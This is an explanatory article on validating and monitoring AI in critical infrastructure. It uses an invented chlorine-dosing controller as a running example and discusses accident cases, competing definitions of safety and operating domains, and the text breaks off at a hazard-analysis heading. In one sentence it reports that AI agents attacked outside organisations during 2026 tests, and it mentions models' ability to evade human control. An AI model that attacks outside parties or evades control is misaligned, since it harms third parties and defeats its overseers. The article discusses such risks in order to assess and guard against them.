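# AI safety in critical infrastructure: what it should cover, and how AI systems are validated before release and monitored in use

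## What do critical infrastructure, verification and validation mean?

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport and health care whose failure would seriously harm a society. Governments draw up their own lists. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 16 sectors whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, or public health or safety (quoted in Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024, *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*). The list includes shops and sports leagues as well as energy, dams, hospitals and waterworks, so a program's sector gives only a rough idea of how dangerous the program is. Laplante and colleagues suggest looking within each sector at how much the AI does unaided. In health care, they count a system as critical once it acts autonomously.

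Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as pumps, valves and breakers. Joint guidance from CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) uses a definition that also includes building management and fire control systems. Information technology, by contrast, refers to the computers that handle bills, records and email. A fault in operational technology can have a direct physical effect, such as opening a valve, rather than only producing an error such as a wrong bill.

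Engineers have used AI in the broad sense, such as statistical models and machine learning, in these plants for many years, according to the same guidance. Large language models and AI agents, which take actions through software tools, are more recent.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe an industrial site. It sorts devices and networks into levels from 0, the equipment that touches the physical process, to 5, the company's business network. The examples of AI in the table come from CISA and ASD's ACSC.

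| Level | What sits there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Mainly a source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, small industrial computers that run one process | Local anomaly detection with a small, pre-trained model |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the "historian", a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance; advice to operators |
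| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Business analysis that combines plant data with office data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC want to keep roughly this division. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and they advise operators to limit AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

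The levels show where software sits, but they are a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be. A maintenance model at level 3 doesn't directly control a pump, but if it misses a worn bearing and the staff have stopped inspecting bearings themselves, the pump still fails.

### An invented example: chlorine dosing

Later sections use the following invented example. A water utility takes its supply from a river and adds chlorine to kill disease-causing microbes. Its operators currently choose the dose. A vendor offers the utility a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to past records rather than rules an engineer wrote. In the first phase, the controller recommends a dose and an operator accepts or rejects it. In the second phase, the controller sets the dose itself.

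The invented controller has six inputs:

- the flow of water through the plant
- the water's temperature
- its acidity (pH)
- its cloudiness
- a measure of the organic matter dissolved in it
- the residual, which is the chlorine still present when the water leaves the plant

Its output is a single number, the chlorine dose in milligrams per litre. An ordinary local controller, which the utility already owns, multiplies the dose by the flow and runs the chlorine pump at the resulting rate. At a dose of 2 milligrams per litre and a flow of 200 litres per second, the pump adds 0.4 grams of chlorine a second, or about 35 kilograms a day. In Purdue terms, the first phase is operator advice at level 3, and the second is process control at levels 1 and 2, although the model may be identical in both.

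The controller can hurt people by adding too little chlorine or too much. Impurities in the water use up some of the chlorine (the demand), and the remainder (the residual) protects the public: residual = dose − demand. Suppose the demand on a normal day is 1.2 milligrams per litre, so a dose of 2 leaves a residual of 0.8. If a storm washes soil into the river and the demand climbs to 1.9, the same dose leaves only 0.1. Microbes may then survive as far as the tap, and people who drink the water may fall ill. Now suppose the controller raises the dose to 4 and keeps it there after the river clears. Demand returns to 1.2, and the residual rises to 2.8. Too much chlorine makes water unpleasant to drink, and a gross overdose can injure people directly. Chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products that are a health concern over years of exposure.

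The two errors lie in opposite directions, so the utility cannot make the controller safe just by setting it to dose higher or lower. Switching off the pump is not a safe fallback either. Feedback from the outlet sensor is also delayed, because the sensor measures water that was dosed some time earlier.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation is checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws much the same distinction in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, and adds that only validation requires knowledge of the user, the use and the context. A vendor with a specification can therefore verify a product in its own laboratory, but it cannot validate the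 product there without learning a good deal about the customer. NIST treats testing as one of several methods that can serve either purpose.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional organisation that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead with few false alarms, and hopes to cut maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power company with 200 generators writes a specification from these goals. Each month, the model must flag at least 95 per cent of the generators that are within 30 days of failing and no more than 5 per cent of the healthy ones. The vendor's model achieves exactly those rates, so it passes verification.

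In a typical month, though, only 2 of the 200 generators are close to failure. On average, the model flags 1.9 of them, along with 9.9 (5 per cent) of the other 198. The maintenance crew therefore gets about twelve alarms, ten of them false. The crew takes sound machines apart, costs go up, and staff soon start to ignore the alarms. The model meets its specification, but the company cannot use it. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the specification would have had to limit false alarms to just under 1 per cent of healthy generators. Working out that limit requires knowing how rarely this company's generators fail, which depends on the setting rather than the model.

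People use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Laplante and colleagues give a systems-engineering definition of validation that requires a system to satisfy "specified requirements", which sounds a lot like verification. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation set" for data they hold back to choose between versions of a model, which has nothing to do with customers' needs. NIST was still collecting comments on how to define the terms for AI when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026. A buyer who reads that a product is "validated" should ask what it was validated against and where.

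### Who checks what, and when

The checks begin with the model developer, who gathers data, trains the model and tests it on records it has not seen. According to NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, test planning can start as early as the design stage, along with a check that the assumptions behind the data fit the place where the system will be used. The equipment vendor, sometimes the same firm, then builds the model into a product and verifies the product against its specification.

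The next stage is pre-market review, which covers any check that a system must pass before anyone sells it or puts it into service. A regulator may do the checking, or an outside body, or the maker under a regulator's rules. Whether the law requires such a review depends on the sector and the country, which a later section discusses. In the United States, much of the division of labour is voluntary. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes a Department of Homeland Security framework that assigns responsibilities to AI developers, infrastructure operators, public agencies and others without binding any of them.

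The next stage is deployment, which the operator (the water utility in the invented example) carries out with an integrator, the firm that connects the product to the plant's existing equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the operator test the system in steps, first on equipment set up purely for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from the live plant. These include "hardware in the loop" setups, where real controllers run against a simulated process. The system should go into the live plant only after these tests, and should be tested further there. Most of the validation has to happen during deployment, because that is when the product is first used with the actual pumps, sensors and staff.

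Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in use. The operator compares the system's output with what happens in the plant, records errors and arranges recalibration. The vendor supplies updates and, if the operator has negotiated for it, a warning whenever the vendor discovers that the AI can give bad advice. A regulator may return after an accident or a major change. An update can also mean repeating earlier steps, since a retrained model may behave differently from the one that passed the original tests.

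This sequence is weakest at the handover. NIST observes in its 2025 outline that a developer knows the model in depth but seldom knows how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks technical insight. In the invented example, the developer may never learn that the river turns brown every November, and the utility may never learn that most of the training records came from summer.

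### Why learned components are harder to check

In ordinary control software, a person wrote the rules and another person can read them. If a rule changes the dose when the temperature drops below 5 degrees, a tester can try 4 and 6 degrees and have good reason to expect the same behaviour further out on either side. With a learned component, engineers write only part of the specification, and the training data supply the rest. The invented utility can write down the residual it wants, but nobody writes down how the dose should change when the water is both very cold and very cloudy. The model learns that from past records, and if they contain no such day, its output is a guess. Reading the data in place of a specification seldom works because, as NIST points out, the data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Testing everything is also impractical, since six inputs at ten settings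 each make a million combinations, and the behaviour between tested points remains hard to infer. NIST concludes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that evaluation will often yield likelihoods instead of definite answers. (A dosing model could be small enough for proofs of limited properties.) These limits are hard to reconcile with what infrastructure operators ask for. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a note that opens NIST's work on guidance for these sectors, lists deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the requirements. Determinism alone would not help much, because a model can always return the same answer to the same input and still behave unexpectedly on an input that no one has tried.

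Accuracy can also change after installation, even if nobody touches the software. Engineers call it drift when a change over time in the data or the process makes a model less accurate. In the invented example, the utility might start to draw on a second river, or replace a sensor with one that reads slightly higher, and the relationship that the model learned would no longer hold. Ordinary software can go wrong for the same reason, since a hand-written dosing rule for one river may be a bad rule for another. But an engineer can find the outdated assumption in the code and correct it, whereas a learned model keeps producing plausible numbers, and people notice the error only when they compare those numbers with an independent measurement. NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound, especially those for AI, because the surroundings change and some systems continue to learn in service.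 Continued testing or monitoring is the usual way to assess the validity of systems already in use, according to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). A validation result for the chlorine controller would thus apply to one river, one set of sensors and a stated period, and the utility would need to check again when any of these changed.

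## What should AI safety cover?

Validation depends on the setting, but much of the work called AI safety starts with developers testing a model on its own, before anyone has decided where to install it. Critics want a broader definition of safety but disagree about how to broaden it. Some argue about whether safety is a property of the model alone or of the whole system, including the equipment, people and procedures around the model. Others argue about whether safety covers only injury and damage or also distress, discrimination and harm to democratic institutions. Answering one question does not settle the other, since many safety engineers study the whole plant but count only physical harm, while a developer can test an isolated model for racial bias.

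### Model or system?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) rejects this definition as too narrow. The chlorine controller's output, for example, is a dose, and the dose that was safe on a normal day was too low after the storm. Nobody can tell whether a dose is harmful without knowing the state of the river. Cloudiness is one of the controller's inputs, so a tester could at least check whether it doses sensibly for cloudy water. But the controller has no input for whether the pump delivered the dose, or for how long the water then sits in the pipes.

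Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the general argument that most defences against misuse have to operate outside the model, for example in email scanners. In each of their examples, the model lacks the information that separates good use from bad. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, has the text of an ordinary email, and the model that writes it never sees the malicious page behind the link. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

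They allow a few exceptions for content that is objectionable however it is used, naming AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They also see red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as a useful early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

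The essay is less useful for infrastructure than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies "less strongly" to other failures such as accidents, which are the main worry with a dosing controller. Some of its premises, such as the claim that the hard part of making a bioweapon is the laboratory work and not the information, describe the situation in early 2024 and need rechecking with each generation of models.

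### What went wrong in real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a widely cited list of technical safety problems with real accidents.

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Press coverage focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. An operator employed by Uber was in the car to take over in such situations, but she was looking at her phone. Managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

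In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. The NTSB found that the car's software could not recognise the truck. The driver could have braked, but he had come to rely on the automation, and checking his attention through his handling of the steering wheel did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe argue that both products were in effect being tested in public, so everyone should have expected the software to fail. Safety therefore depended on the protection around the software, and in both systems the intended human backup failed.

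Their third case is a tool for advising on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson. The developers could not get at patient records because of privacy law, so they used official guidelines and journal articles instead. The advice was often too general to help, and the program closed without any doctor trusting it enough to use it on patients. (Raji and Dobbe partly blame its inability to absorb a drug breakthrough of 2018, which cannot explain the closure, since the article they cite for it appeared in 2017.)

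Raji and Dobbe also overstate the Uber finding a little. According to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the NTSB named the operator's role as the probable cause and listed the company's failures in risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often accidents happen this way. The model's quality did matter, since a detector that recognised the pedestrian or the truck might well have prevented the death in that case. But testing the detector alone would have missed most of what the investigators criticised.

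The same thing could happen at the invented utility in its first phase, when the controller only recommends a dose. After several hundred good recommendations, a busy operator may accept the next one without checking the river. If that happened on the night of the storm, nobody would have checked the dose, even though the utility's paperwork would list the operator as the safeguard.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

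Dobbe's alternative comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around complex and dangerous systems such as aircraft, and above all from the work of Nancy Leveson. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of components, people and surroundings working together. Dobbe relies heavily on one of Leveson's lessons, that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because a component can meet its specification exactly and still contribute to an accident. Leveson found that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the two decades before her 2012 book came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Nor is high reliability necessary, because people can design a system to tolerate mistakes. Dobbe gives the example of aviation, where weather forecasts are sometimes wrong but crews get updated measurements and train for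 sudden changes.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended. The AUC in the title is a common score for a model's accuracy.

 

In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe sets out four conditions that any controller, human or automatic, has to meet. For the chlorine controller they come out as follows:

- Goal: the controller needs objectives and safety constraints. The utility wants enough chlorine at every tap and too much at none.
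- Action: the controller must be able to affect the process. A perfect dose does nothing if the chlorine tank is empty.
- Observation: the controller must be able to find out the state of the process. This one reads the residual at the plant's outlet but not at the taps.
- Model: the controller must contain a good enough model of the process, and a human controller also needs a sense of how the AI behaves.

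Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model no longer matches the process, which could happen after the utility starts drawing on a second river. The controller may then take a wrong action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long. A dose of 4 milligrams per litre that was right when it began but continues after the river has cleared is an error of the last kind. A laboratory test of the learned model mainly checks the model condition, so someone has to examine the plant to check the other three conditions.

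### Capabilities that travel with the model

The case for testing models themselves is stronger for general-purpose models, which are built for many tasks rather than one stated use. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system level, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of work. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on roads with a certain layout, speed limit and weather. Upstream safety concerns features of a model that reach beyond any one application, such as an ability to evade human control or to explain how to make bombs.

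A good argument for upstream testing is that the developer can run one test on behalf of every operator. A general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws brings that ability to a waterworks, a hospital and a railway alike, whether or not anyone there has a use for it. Without upstream testing, each operator would have to discover this separately, and most are badly placed to do so. Habli (2024) points out in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that organisations deploying such a model often lack access to it and to its training and test data. A model can also do harm before it is put to any particular use, as happened in 2026 when AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests (a later section describes these incidents).

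This is a convincing answer to who should test what, but it does not make safety a property of the model. The manufacturer of a pipe fitting is the right party to test it for lead, which stays in the fitting wherever it is installed, but the lead is dangerous in a drinking-water main and of little concern in a sealed heating circuit. Similarly, a model's ability to attack software matters a great deal if the model can send commands over the plant's network, and far less if its only output is a number between 0 and 5 that a separate device checks. The utility therefore needs the developer's test result as one input to its own analysis.

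Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that such models are too complex for anyone to specify fully what they should and should not do, and that safety-critical users will often do better with simpler ones. Choosing a simpler model is sound advice for chlorine dosing, since a model with six inputs and one output has no unrelated abilities. But his premises do not quite show that safe general-purpose AI is a contradiction. If safety is a property of whole systems, a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and a system that tolerates inaccurate weather forecasts could in principle tolerate a language model's mistakes too. Whether anyone can show this for a particular plant is a practical question.

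### Which harms count?

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the definition of safety used in safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. A system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Few useful systems are free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The next section covers that decision, including Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of how AI developers set risk thresholds. Harm to health has traditionally meant death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological trauma. Designers also pay attention to mental overload, largely because an overloaded pilot is more likely to crash.

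For the chlorine controller, the baseline covers illness from underdosed water, injury from a gross overdose, corroded pipes, and dead fish if the utility flushes heavily chlorinated water into the river. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety engineers settled on such harms because nearly everyone agrees they are bad, people can usually see and measure them, and older machines could cause few other kinds.

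Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked for more in the journal *Science* in 2023. They wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making advanced AI safe means reducing the risks to those values as well. In the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition. Fearnley and colleagues list the four kinds of harm that the institute wanted it to include:

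- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a hiring program that discriminates
- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- structural harm, such as the erosion of democratic institutions
- harm in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions for the people who help to build AI

Others thought this scope was too broad. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that safety now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to requiring the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs.

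### Psychological harm, but not systemic harm?

Fearnley and colleagues propose a compromise that adds psychological harm to the baseline but leaves out systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities and social structures, such as entrenched discrimination or weaker democratic norms. They don't dispute that systemic harm is serious, but they argue that safety assessors cannot handle it with their current methods. An assessor identifies a possible harm, estimates its likelihood and severity, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Democratic norms erode over years and for political, cultural and economic reasons, so the assessor has no defensible way to estimate how much a given model will contribute. Fearnley and colleagues would leave such harms to the wider field of ethical AI, which they see as including safe AI.

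Fearnley and colleagues argue that psychological harm is easier to include. Clinicians already have questionnaires that measure distress, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 set a precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological". They show how an assessor might use a bow-tie diagram, an existing risk-assessment tool. The assessor puts an unwanted event in the middle, in their example a chatbot that produces abusive text. Causes go on the left, such as poor monitoring by the developer, with measures that could prevent the event, such as more adversarial testing. Consequences go on the right, such as minor or major psychological harm, with measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. They offer the diagram only as an illustration. It is a reasonable way to organise the problem, but it doesn't show how likely the distress is.

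Their definition of psychological harm is also very broad, since it includes passing frustration as well as mental illness. They reply that this does not make it easier to call a system unsafe, because the risk of harm must still be unacceptable. The judgement then depends heavily on what counts as "unacceptable", and few sectors have agreed on a limit for distress.

AI systems could also cause psychological harm to the operators of a waterworks. Researchers who studied Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service, warned that it could take all the easy cases and leave clinicians with only the difficult ones, so that they burn out sooner. The researchers did not measure this effect. A dosing controller that runs the plant on calm days and hands over to operators during storms could do the same to them. Tired operators make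 more mistakes, so the baseline would already include part of this harm.

The line Fearnley and colleagues draw around systemic harm is harder to defend. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and used a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families fell into debt and lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. Dobbe argues that an ordinary hazard analysis would have found the danger if analysts had treated the families as part of the process. On this view, a false accusation is a control error with foreseeable effects, and the remedy is a constraint on the system, such as a proper route of appeal. Dobbe is writing with hindsight, and his argument works best where identifiable officials make decisions about identifiable people. It is less useful for analysing a slow loss of trust in government.

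Unequal water service raises the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that water takes 4 hours to reach a near district, where 90 per cent of the utility's customers live, and 48 hours to reach a far district at the end of old pipes, where the other 10 per cent live. Chlorine in the pipes halves every 24 hours, and the utility wants at least 0.2 milligrams per litre at every tap. With a residual of 0.8 at the plant's outlet, the far district gets exactly 0.2. If the developer trained the controller to save chlorine, and it holds the outlet at 0.6, the near district gets about 0.53 and the far district only 0.15. The average over all customers is still about 0.5, well above the minimum, and none of the controller's six inputs would reveal the shortfall.

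The possible illness in the far district is a physical harm, though many people would call it systemic if that district is also the poorer one. A technician can measure the shortfall with a chlorine test at a few taps, and existing methods can deal with it as long as someone reports the results by district. The remedy involves a choice between people, because returning the outlet to 0.8 protects the far district but raises the level in the near one to about 0.71, with a stronger taste and more by-products than those customers need to put up with. Habli, who defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", includes the question of who finds the risk unacceptable in the assessment and wants the people affected to help answer it. A safety assessment is of little use for explaining why the far district still has old pipes, or for predicting whether its residents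 will stop trusting public water. Fearnley and colleagues have a stronger argument on these questions.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, who both worked on that proposal, take no side in their paper on concept creep. The term comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words connected with harm gradually widen. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children. Its meaning spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended act. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread in both directions since people began to apply it to AI. It now covers systemic injustice and the risk of human extinction, which are new kinds of concern, and milder harms such as low mood after using social media. They support this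 with selected quotations from governments, researchers and campaign groups but do not count how usage has changed, so their evidence is stronger on the direction of the shift than on its size.

Some see benefits in a wider meaning of AI safety because it leads risk managers to look for harms they would once have missed. It also makes anyone who writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, spell out which harms it covers. But researchers have split into camps over the field's purpose, and engineers can't test for safety if the word covers everything. Developers can also present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

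Fearnley and Habli report that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, in *AI safety for everyone* (2025), trace AI safety back to systems engineering and regret that the recent focus on existential risk may have overshadowed decades of work on robust and reliable systems. A water utility depends on that work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What is AI safety? What do we want it to be?* (2025), explain that where the boundary of AI safety is drawn influences what researchers read, whom they work with, who joins policy debates and who has to provide assurance. For example, if the utility's contract leaves unequal service out of "safety", the safety engineer has no duty to test the taps in an outlying district, and the utility should assign that job to someone else.

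The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, from CISA, ASD's ACSC and other allied cyber agencies, defines safety much more narrowly. In it, "safety" on its own always means functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its warning against letting language models make safety decisions therefore covers a decision such as when to cut off an overdosing pump, but not every decision that could hurt somebody. The narrow meaning suits engineers, who have an established standard for control and protection equipment, IEC 61508. It would suit the far district less well, because the water there could stay below 0.2 even if every protective device at the plant worked correctly.

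Fearnley and Habli ask people to state which meaning they have in mind. This matters in practice to a buyer because each meaning requires different measurements before release. The table applies the main definitions to the invented utility or to a general-purpose model it might buy instead.

| What "safety" means | What someone would have to measure before release | Who could measure it | Does a method exist? |
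|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful outputs (*International AI Safety Report*) | How often the model gives dangerous answers or doses under test conditions | The developer or an outside tester | Partly; test conditions differ from real use |
| Limits on dangerous abilities (the upstream safety of McDermid and colleagues) | Whether a general-purpose model can, for example, attack software or evade control | The developer or an outside tester with access to the model | Partly; the result does not show what the model could do in a particular plant |
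| Functional safety (CISA and ASD's ACSC) | Whether pump controls, alarms and cut-offs work when needed | The vendor and the integrator | Yes for conventional equipment; learned components are harder |
| No unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment (the safety-science baseline) | The likelihood and severity of illness, injury and damage with this river, plant and staff | The utility, with data from the vendor | Yes, though it needs local data and a decision on acceptable risk |
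| The baseline plus psychological harm (Fearnley and colleagues) | Also the workload and distress of operators and customers | The utility, with mental health specialists | Partly; questionnaires exist, but agreed limits mostly do not |
| The baseline plus societal harm (Lazar and Nelson; the Ada Lovelace Institute) | Also chlorine levels by district, and long-term effects on fairness and public trust | The utility for chlorine levels; public bodies and residents for the rest | Yes for differences between districts; no accepted method for long-term effects |

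## How are intended use, hazards and acceptable risk defined?

Before anyone can test a system for safety, in any of these senses, someone has to write down where the system will operate, which of its states are dangerous, and how much risk people will accept from it. A vendor who doesn't make these decisions explicitly still makes them implicitly, because every test covers only some conditions and every pass mark allows some failures.

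The first step is to define the intended use, meaning what the system does, for whom, and with how much authority. The hypothetical chlorine controller's intended use changes when it goes from recommending doses to setting them. This removes a person who might catch a bad dose, so the utility has to revisit the decisions below before making the change.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions that engineers design and test a system to work in. The idea comes from automated driving, where it is called the "operational design domain", and has since spread to aviation and other fields. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort the conditions for an aircraft component into three groups: its environment, its operation and its own health. The table applies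 these groups to the chlorine controller, using invented figures.

| Group | What the utility writes down | A day outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | River water between 2 and 24 °C, with cloudiness of up to 50 units | A flood pushes the cloudiness to 200 |
| Operation | Flow of 100 to 300 litres per second, from the present river only | The utility starts to draw on a second river |
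| System health | All six inputs available, from sensors that staff calibrated within the past month | Mud coats the cloudiness sensor |

Kaakai and colleagues use a take-off system to show how such a description can go wrong. Its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or someone missed a requirement that will be discovered in service. The developers also have too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The software around it has to recognise lower airports and handle them another way. The model's domain is therefore smaller than the domain of the product that contains it.

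A condition that nobody thought to list is harder to deal with. Suppose a farm upstream of the invented utility spills ammonia into the river. Ammonia reacts with chlorine, so the water would need a higher dose, but all six inputs would look normal at first. The residual would fall only when the underdosed water reached the outlet. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not catch such cases, because engineers would have listed the condition if they had known how to detect it.

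For a learned component, the domain also has to form part of the specification. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. No obvious formula links the model's inputs to the weight, so the engineers cannot specify the right output for each input. Instead, they specify statistical accuracy and require a second output that marks the estimate as valid only while the inputs lie inside the domain.

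A statistical requirement of this kind means little unless the domain also states how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must match the frequencies found where the system is used. This gives the right average, but the utility also needs a separate result for storms, because the average can be high even when the system fails in the cases that matter most. If storms make up 1 per cent of the utility's hours, a representative test of 1,000 hours contains ten stormy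 ones, and a controller that fails only in those ten scores 99 per cent.

### Khlaaf's case for requiring a domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessors should define an operating domain for any AI system, including general-purpose models. She says most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where it will be used. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its risks to be assessed this way. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by approving a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than approving "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf likewise proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

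Khlaaf's domain extends beyond physical conditions and has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the organisation's assets. An assessor works through combinations of these and asks what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier do not represent all skin tones properly, so the classifier is more likely to miss cancers in patients who are not white. For the chlorine controller, the utility would have to state the operator's role in the first phase under the category of people. An operator who is supposed to correct bad doses needs time and independent readings, whereas one serving as a "warm body", another role on Khlaaf's list, would not.

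This is a proposal, and Khlaaf does not test whether assessors who use her categories find more hazards. The basic argument holds without that evidence, because if nobody has stated a domain and the controller underdoses during a flood, the vendor can blame the utility for using the controller in a flood, and the utility can blame the vendor for a faulty product.

### Deriving a domain from records

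Experts usually write the domain by hand early in a project, which is difficult when the conditions affect one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from past records instead. Each record of acceptable operation becomes an anchor point. A new state gets a score for its closeness to each anchor, αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2), where dᵢ is the distance between them on a scale set by how tightly the records cluster. The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines the scores:

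α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

If only two records lie near today's conditions, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, then α = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. The engineers use records they held back to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than an agreed share of good states.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose real domain they already knew. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted belonged to the domain. But when they set the threshold to exclude about 10 per cent of states like those in the records, the method accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test states for one part and 46 per cent for the other. This was because the records did not cover large areas of the domain. At the invented utility, records from a few mild years would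 put most storms outside the domain, so the controller would hand over to the operators in the worst weather. Although this is cautious, it may not be safe.

The opposite error, including unsafe conditions in the domain, is more serious. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a derived domain shows which conditions are well recorded, not which are safe. If the plant has underdosed every November for ten years, the domain will still include November. They present the method as a supplement to expert judgement and as one piece of evidence among several.

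In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid doubt that an operating domain written in human terms can describe the conditions in which a learned component works. The component receives arrays of numbers, not the roads, fog and pedestrians that people see. A widely used image detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, in a scene that would not have troubled a person. Fog may be hard for a driver and easy for a model, or the reverse. Ryan and McDermid fear that a detailed written domain will give engineers false confidence, and they propose probing the trained model to find out where it works. Engineers could then design protection around the gaps, and retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Probing should be easier for a dosing model with six numeric inputs than for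 a model that takes camera images, though someone would still have to say which dose was right at each point.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. A written description of the domain is still useful for deciding what to test and when to hand over control, but the utility should expect the controller to perform badly in some of the conditions it covers.

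### Hazard analysis, step by step

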